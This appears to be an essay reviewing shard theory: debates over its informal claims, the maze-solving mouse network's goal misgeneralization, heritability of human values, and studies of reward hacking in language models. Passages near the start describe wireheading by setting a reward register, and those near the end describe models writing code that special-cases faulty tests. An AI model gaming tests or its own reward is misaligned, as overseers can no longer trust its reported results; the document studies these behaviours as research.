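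Lang divided the argument into several claims. He fully agreed that the details of training, such as how the agent explores and the order of its tasks, determine how it behaves. He took no position on the claims that the usual division of alignment into choosing a good objective and getting the system to adopt it makes little sense, and that reinforcement learning produces "actors, not graders", meaning agents that do not choose actions by maximising an internal score. His response shows that someone can accept Turner's account of training and still worry about wireheading. Lang described how a very capable agent with a strong drive to explore might wirehead if it learns that it has a reward register, becomes curious about setting it to a high value, and fails to consider how that would change its goals.

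His smaller claims were also easier to correct. One commenter pointed out that some training methods do produce graders. AlphaZero, which learned to play chess, uses a learned evaluation of positions to guide its search for a move. The commenter thought the real claim was that such an agent thinks mostly about the game, such as how to put pressure on the opponent's queen, rather than about the grader.

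Of the three, Anthis's scheme is the most useful to a newcomer who wants to know why anyone makes the claim, and Lang's to someone who wants to argue with it. LawrenceC's list has been used most like a definition. For example, the 2026 LessWrong post *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* begins by copying out its nine theses.

### Informal hypotheses and exact predictions

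Neither list gave a formal definition, and Turner argued with Krakovna about whether he needed one. Their disagreement arose from a mathematical argument that Krakovna and Kramar made in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) and in a post on the Alignment Forum. They built on earlier results, some of them Turner's, that most reward functions give an agent an incentive to seek power. They assumed that training gives the agent a goal at random from a "training-compatible" set, which contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. They argued that such an agent would probably seek power in new situations.

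Turner thought the assumption was unrealistic, and illustrated why with a network he and colleagues had studied. The network steers a mouse through mazes, and in training the cheese was always in the five-by-five area in the top-right corner. The training-compatible set puts no limit on what a reward function does in new mazes, so it includes one that rewards the mouse there only for reaching the bottom-left square. If goals came at random from this set, the mouse would be very unlikely to head for the top right or for the cheese, yet Turner had predicted both before seeing how it behaved. He anticipated the complaint that his reasoning was informal, and wrote that it was "better to be informal and right than to be formal and wrong".

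Krakovna answered that when you are informal, it is hard to tell whether you are right. Turner had used words like "motivations" without defining them, so she could not tell whether his view conflicted with others. Nothing she had read ruled out modelling shards as subagents that have utility functions and become active in certain contexts. She wanted definitions, though she did not want him to spend hundreds of hours proving theorems. She also thought it a bad sign that someone outside his team had written the clearest summary of shard theory's claims.

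Turner replied that only the hypothesis was informal, and that anyone could grade the prediction that the mouse tends to go to the top-right corner and looks for cheese once there. He agreed that shard theory needed more precision, and said the maze project had helped him towards a more mechanistic definition of an agent made of shards.

He is right that a vague hypothesis can lead to a prediction that turns out to be false. But some of his predictions were also vague. One was that the mouse sometimes pursues the cheese and sometimes goes to the corner, which would be correct whether it pursued the cheese in one maze out of a hundred or in ninety-nine. A larger problem is that nobody else could work out what the hypothesis predicted. Krakovna had asked what shard theory implied about power-seeking. She guessed that power would be useful for most of the goals a shard might have, but she saw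 no way to make this more precise. Turner answered that his comments were not meant to make positive claims for shard theory. If only the people who proposed a hypothesis can derive predictions from it, others can grade those predictions but cannot use the hypothesis themselves.

A formal definition would not have solved everything, however. Another commenter argued that the mouse's behaviour might still be optimal for some reward function, even if nothing in the network represented one. Turner replied that people can nearly always find such a function after the fact. Used this way, reward functions rule out as little as shards do, even though they are exactly defined.

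Turner's experience had made him wary of mathematics. He told Krakovna that he regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on his power-seeking papers, because he thought their terminology made readers worse at thinking about real trained systems. Krakovna, however, had not understood his work on power-seeking until he wrote a paper about it, and she hoped he would now write one about shard theory.

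### Fixed fields in the Shallow Reviews

The annual surveys of the field describe every agenda under fixed headings. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) gives most agendas a one-sentence summary and a theory of change, which explains how the work is meant to make AI safer. Other headings cover the problems the agenda might help with, how difficult a version of alignment it is designed for, the people involved, recent outputs, critiques and funding. Arb Research used a similar format for the 2025 edition.

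But the reviewers fill in much of this themselves. They spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and two in 2025, and several of the classifications are their own best guesses. There is no field for what an agenda predicts or what would count against it, though the theory of change sometimes comes close. For "iterative alignment", the common practice of improving models by adjusting their outputs, one of the assumptions listed is that deception is hard for a model that hasn't practised it. An experiment could disprove this, but in 2024 the reviewers labelled that theory of change "imputed" because they had worked it out themselves.

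Other entries read more like Anthis's Hunch. One agenda in the 2025 edition is to look for connections between deep learning and human learning. Its theory of change is that people learn trust and honesty, so if researchers understand how, they may be able to get AI systems to learn them too.

Anthis's difficulty about the alignment problem itself also remained. The website of *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) sorts agendas by the "orthodox" problems they might help to solve, and lists 24 agendas under the problem that human values are fragile and hard to specify. It takes these problems from a 2023 list by one researcher, davidad, and describes them as "noncanonical" and as part of one view of the field.

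## What would count against shard theory

Turner predicts that an agent that has learned to reach a red exit on the right of a maze will have more than one goal, that it will pursue each goal competently, and that the maze it is in will determine which one it pursues. The prediction would fail if the agent went to the exit in every maze, whatever the exit's colour or position, or if it always went right and ignored red things. It would also fail if the agent navigated unfamiliar mazes badly, or if nothing about a maze helped to predict which way it went.

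An agent that goes to red things when they are in view and goes right when they are not might still want only the red exit, since exits had always been on the right and it would look there first. But an agent that can see the whole maze doesn't need to search, so if it wanted only the exit, it would not walk past one in plain view.

### The mouse and the cheese

Turner's team ran a test of this kind in early 2023, on the network that steers a mouse through mazes. The network receives a picture of the whole maze at every step. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 such networks, the first with the cheese always in the top-right square, the second with it somewhere in the top-right two-by-two area, and so on up to 15 by 15. Turner's team picked the fifth, which had trained on 100,000 mazes until it reached the cheese nearly every time. They then tested it with the cheese placed anywhere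 in the maze.

Each member of the team wrote down predictions during the project, and Turner promised to publish the results whether or not they confirmed his hunches. He also posted a questionnaire asking other people how likely they thought it was that the network had a single objective, several goals active in different contexts, or something weirder. The team had already finished the first phase of experiments, so the questionnaire could test only readers' foresight.

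The informative mazes are those with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner separate. In the first report, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), the mouse reached the cheese in 69.1% of such mazes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), the paper that followed, reported 71.4% in a sample of 5,239. In other mazes the mouse headed for the top-right corner, once when it was only three squares from the cheese.

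Mini and colleagues tried to predict the choice from three distances. They used logistic regression, a standard way of estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁C + b₂S + b₃V

Here p is the probability that the mouse reaches the cheese, C is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, S is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and V is the straight-line distance between those two. The coefficients b₁, b₂ and b₃ were all negative, so the mouse was less likely to reach the cheese as each distance grew. Always guessing "cheese" would be wrong in about 29% of mazes, while the regression was wrong in about 18%. The mouse's choice therefore depended on the maze, as Turner had predicted, though the three distances left much of it unexplained.

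The most important variable for shard theory is V, how close the cheese looks, even through a wall. On the textbook view, an agent values later rewards less, so it should care how many steps away the cheese is, but not about V. If seeing nearby cheese activates a cheese shard, however, V should matter too. Turner had proposed testing this before the project began, and the team presented the result as a success.

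The effect of V had the least support of the three, though it was the prediction that best distinguished shard theory from the textbook view. Leaving V out of the regression lowered its accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%, and in a second batch of 10,000 runs it made no difference. Leaving S out lowered accuracy about as little, but the team could confirm that effect by editing mazes. When they lengthened the path to the cheese and kept the straight-line distances the same, the mouse became less likely to head for it. They also ran the regression on 13 of Langosco's networks. C and S had negative coefficients in all of them, but V's coefficient was zero in three and positive in a fourth. The team came to describe the evidence for V as weak, and Turner wished he had not made it a headline result.

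The team had also expected to find a cheese goal and a corner goal, and for a while they dismissed as exceptions any mazes that fitted neither. They later called this a mistake and concluded that the mouse's goals were richer than those two. The correction was candid, but it shows how easily a prediction of "several goals" can be kept after an unexpected result, because someone can always add another goal. The team also described a possible single-goal account, in which the mouse gains value at every step for being near the corner and a fixed amount for reaching the cheese, and does not know that the cheese ends the game. They doubted that this would fit the data but thought it deserved a fair test.

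### Steering the mouse from inside

Mini and colleagues also looked for the goals inside the network. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. In eleven of them, high numbers marked the position of the cheese. The team replaced the numbers in these eleven with those from another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes if the other maze had its cheese somewhere else, and in 11% if the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carry the position of the cheese, but also something else.

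Raising one of the 32,768 numbers often drew the mouse to the matching place in the maze, but this worked less well for places far from the route to the top right. The team also recorded how the numbers changed when they added cheese to a maze, and subtracted that difference while the mouse was moving. The mouse then mostly ignored the cheese and went towards the top right. This is limited evidence for two goals, because an agent that wanted only cheese might also go to the corner if it could not see any. The team could also make the mouse favour the corner by adding a similar "top-right" difference, and the two edits worked together, which is stronger evidence. However, neither adding the cheese difference nor subtracting the top-right one had any effect.

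A reader asked why the team treated one of these channels as part of the mouse's motivation, when it might instead encode a belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that "motivation" was shorthand for the part of the network that draws the mouse to a place that tracks the cheese's location. He expected any motivation to be made of parts that do not look like motivations. His reply is reasonable, but an agent whose only goal was cheese would also need to represent where the cheese is, so finding the channels does not show that the mouse has several goals.

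*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes a similar study of a game in which the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, and then a gem. In a maze with no locks, the agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first 93% of the time. This looks like a habit left over from training, as one would expect from shard theory. But the network used the same channels for every key, at different strengths, and adding 4.8 to every number in one layer made the agent go for the green key 94% of the time. Turner had said that an agent's goals consist of small circuits that researchers can influence separately. Without a definition of what makes two shards distinct, it is hard to say whether shared channels count against this claim.

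### A network chosen for its mistake

Langosco and colleagues had already shown that the mouse sometimes ignored the cheese and went to the corner. Turner's team chose the network partly because of this goal misgeneralization, so they took little risk in predicting that it would show more than one pattern of behaviour. The harder questions were what determined which pattern appeared and what the network contained.

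A network chosen in this way also cannot show how common such agents are. Mini and colleagues nevertheless suggested that policy networks in general may be well understood as pursuing several context-dependent goals. Langosco's first two networks, which trained with cheese in the smallest areas, did not pursue cheese outside the top-right region. Shard theorists can readily explain this by saying that going to the corner had nearly always been enough, so training hardly rewarded attention to the cheese itself. To turn this into a test, someone would have to predict how large the area must be before a second goal appears.

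A commenter on the Alignment Forum thought the mouse was too weak to be informative, and that a better-trained agent would find the cheese. The commenter proposed using DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning method that also learns a model of the environment. They estimated a 50% chance that it would produce an agent that found the cheese more than 90% of the time in testing, and a 20% chance that the agent would find it more than 99% of the time. Turner said the first result would surprise him somewhat and the second very much. He denied that the mouse was weak, because a network with a quarter as many channels in each layer had also learned to get the cheese every time in training.

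The commenter also suggested scattering the cheese over 25 random squares during training. Turner thought there was a good chance this would produce something closer to a pure cheese-seeker, although even the network trained on the 15-by-15 area sometimes went to the corner. So he did not expect every training process to produce the mouse's mixture of goals.

The bet had clearer terms than most of the debate, but Turner said its outcome would do little to support or undermine shard theory as applied to language models. His reason was that the most capable systems did not rely on elaborate reinforcement learning methods and improved largely through more data and parameters. The same reasoning limits what he can conclude from the mouse. Developers have also trained language models with PPO, the mouse's training method, but a small network trained only on mazes is weak evidence about them whether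 or not it finds the cheese.

### Heritable values

In October 2022, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller raised a different challenge to the shard theory of human values. In *The heritability of human values* (Miller, 2022), he called it a relatively "Blank Slate" theory that conflicted with decades of research. He mainly disputed the assumption that most cortical circuits start out roughly random.

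Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that is due to genetic differences:

h² = V(genes) / V(total)

Miller cited a 2015 analysis of twin studies that covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins. The average heritability was 0.49, and the family people grew up in typically had a negligible effect. He put the heritability of political values at about 40% and listed evidence that religious, moral and food preferences are heritable too. He also argued that if genes only set up some simple rewards before birth, heritability should fall as people gain experience, but it often rises. For intelligence, it goes from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood.

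Pope replied that he himself would have guessed that genes explain about half the variation. Turner answered that a heritable trait need not be hardcoded. Mathematical skill is heritable, for example, but he doubted that evolution had built in circuits for mathematics. Genes might instead affect how certain brain regions learn, or how their neurons first connect at random. He also saw no reason why inborn rewards could not differ between people or change with age. Steven Byrnes gave a similar explanation for the rise in heritability. A girl whose inborn rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing cannot adopt those ideas until she encounters them.

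These replies work because heritability figures don't show how genes work. The figures may not even separate genes from experience cleanly. Sasha Gusev, a critic of twin studies, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability* that twin models also count interactions between genes and the family environment as heritability. Suppose an inborn liking for company leads to a strong friendship shard only in sociable families. A twin study could attribute this to genes, even though it is the kind of process shard theory describes.

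But moderate heritability can't be evidence for shard theory if it couldn't have been evidence against it. Pope said shard theory probably rules out only extreme genetic determinism, which Miller was not defending. Turner's reply still rules out the more specific claim that an inborn circuit responds to an abstract, learned concept such as death.

Evolutionary psychologists have proposed several mechanisms that might depend on such circuits, including ones for recognising kin, detecting cheats and choosing mates. One of shard theory's two authors wrote that he had not read much evolutionary psychology but expected to find most of it implausible, because genes cannot access a learned world model. But Turner would not have given up the whole theory if this bold prediction failed. He told Miller that the assumption about the cortex was not essential to the account of how reward forms values.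 If it were false, he would put less weight on that account and look for other influences.

### Language models and reward

Turner later explained why he had stopped developing the theory, and none of his reasons was a result that counted against it. Some people had told him that everyone already knew it, or that they had invented it long before, though he did not think they understood it. He felt he was failing to communicate many of his intuitions. Theoretical progress also seemed less important while he had not confirmed that real systems develop several situational shards. He believed the mouse later gave him evidence that they do.

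By March 2026, many language models wrote out their reasoning, known as chain of thought, before they answered. In *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a LessWrong user asked what people now made of the theory. One commenter replied that it described current language models fairly well, since they are not maximisers and do not treat reward as their goal, but expected both to change as systems became more intelligent and reflective. A smarter network might form an accurate concept of reward itself, while a simpler one represents only the things that usually come with it.

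The user who had asked was unsure whether this was a criticism, because LawrenceC's nine theses include the claim that agentic shards will take control from the others. That claim is a serious problem for testing the theory. A model with many goals fits the first thesis, and if a model has only one, someone can say that an agentic shard has already taken over. Neither observation can count against the theory until it specifies when the takeover happens.

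Turner's claims about reward are easier to test. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025), Azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (Turner's username) studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without achieving the task's purpose. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with an incorrect test case and an instruction that encouraged hacking, such as writing code that special-cases the faulty test. They discarded every solution that hacked, removed the instruction, and trained the model on the remaining solutions. The model then hacked more than it had before training on the same kind of problem.

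The training examples included the model's reasoning as well as its code. Half of them mentioned a test case, and about a third stated an intention to pass the tests. Turner called the result a win for the view that "reward reinforces previous computations". The training had selected honest answers but also strengthened the thoughts about hacking that came before them. He acknowledged that he had not predicted this exact result, but said the view had led him to the line of research.

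This was close to the wording he had withdrawn in 2022 because it was not true in general. A commenter on *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* explained that training makes the written reasoning more likely by changing the network in whatever way most easily produces those words. The computation it strengthens may differ from the one that originally produced them. The experiment is therefore better evidence about written reasoning than about the computations inside the network.

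The same training increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. Every model still hacked more after this training than after training that kept the instruction in place.

It is harder to say whether such a model pursues reward. Training favoured honest solutions, so a model that had learned to do what training favoured should have hacked less. But the model also became more focused on passing tests, which is close to pursuing a score. Turner already thought that agents would probably care about reward to some extent, so a model that sometimes chases a score does not refute him. A model that did whatever its grader rewarded, across unrelated tasks and even when this conflicted with everything that had earned reward before, would be much stronger evidence against him.

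Azarbal later described a training method, recontextualization, that reverses the procedure. The model answers under instructions that discourage misbehaviour, then trains on those answers under more permissive instructions. In related work on "inoculation prompting", researchers told a model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. The model still learned to hack, but the hacking no longer led to wider misbehaviour. So what a model learns from a rewarded action depends partly on the accompanying instructions, which fits Turner's view that reward alone does not determine an agent's goals.

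Commenters suggested two experiments that would test his explanation more directly. One was to train the model on the final answers without the reasoning. The commenter who proposed this expected the increase in hacking to mostly vanish. If it did not, the strengthened thoughts could not be the main cause. The other was to continue training on honest solutions for much longer. The commenter who proposed this expected hacking to fall below its original level and perhaps approach zero. That would count against the thesis that an agent's values depend heavily on the path its training took, because the early increase would have had little lasting effect.
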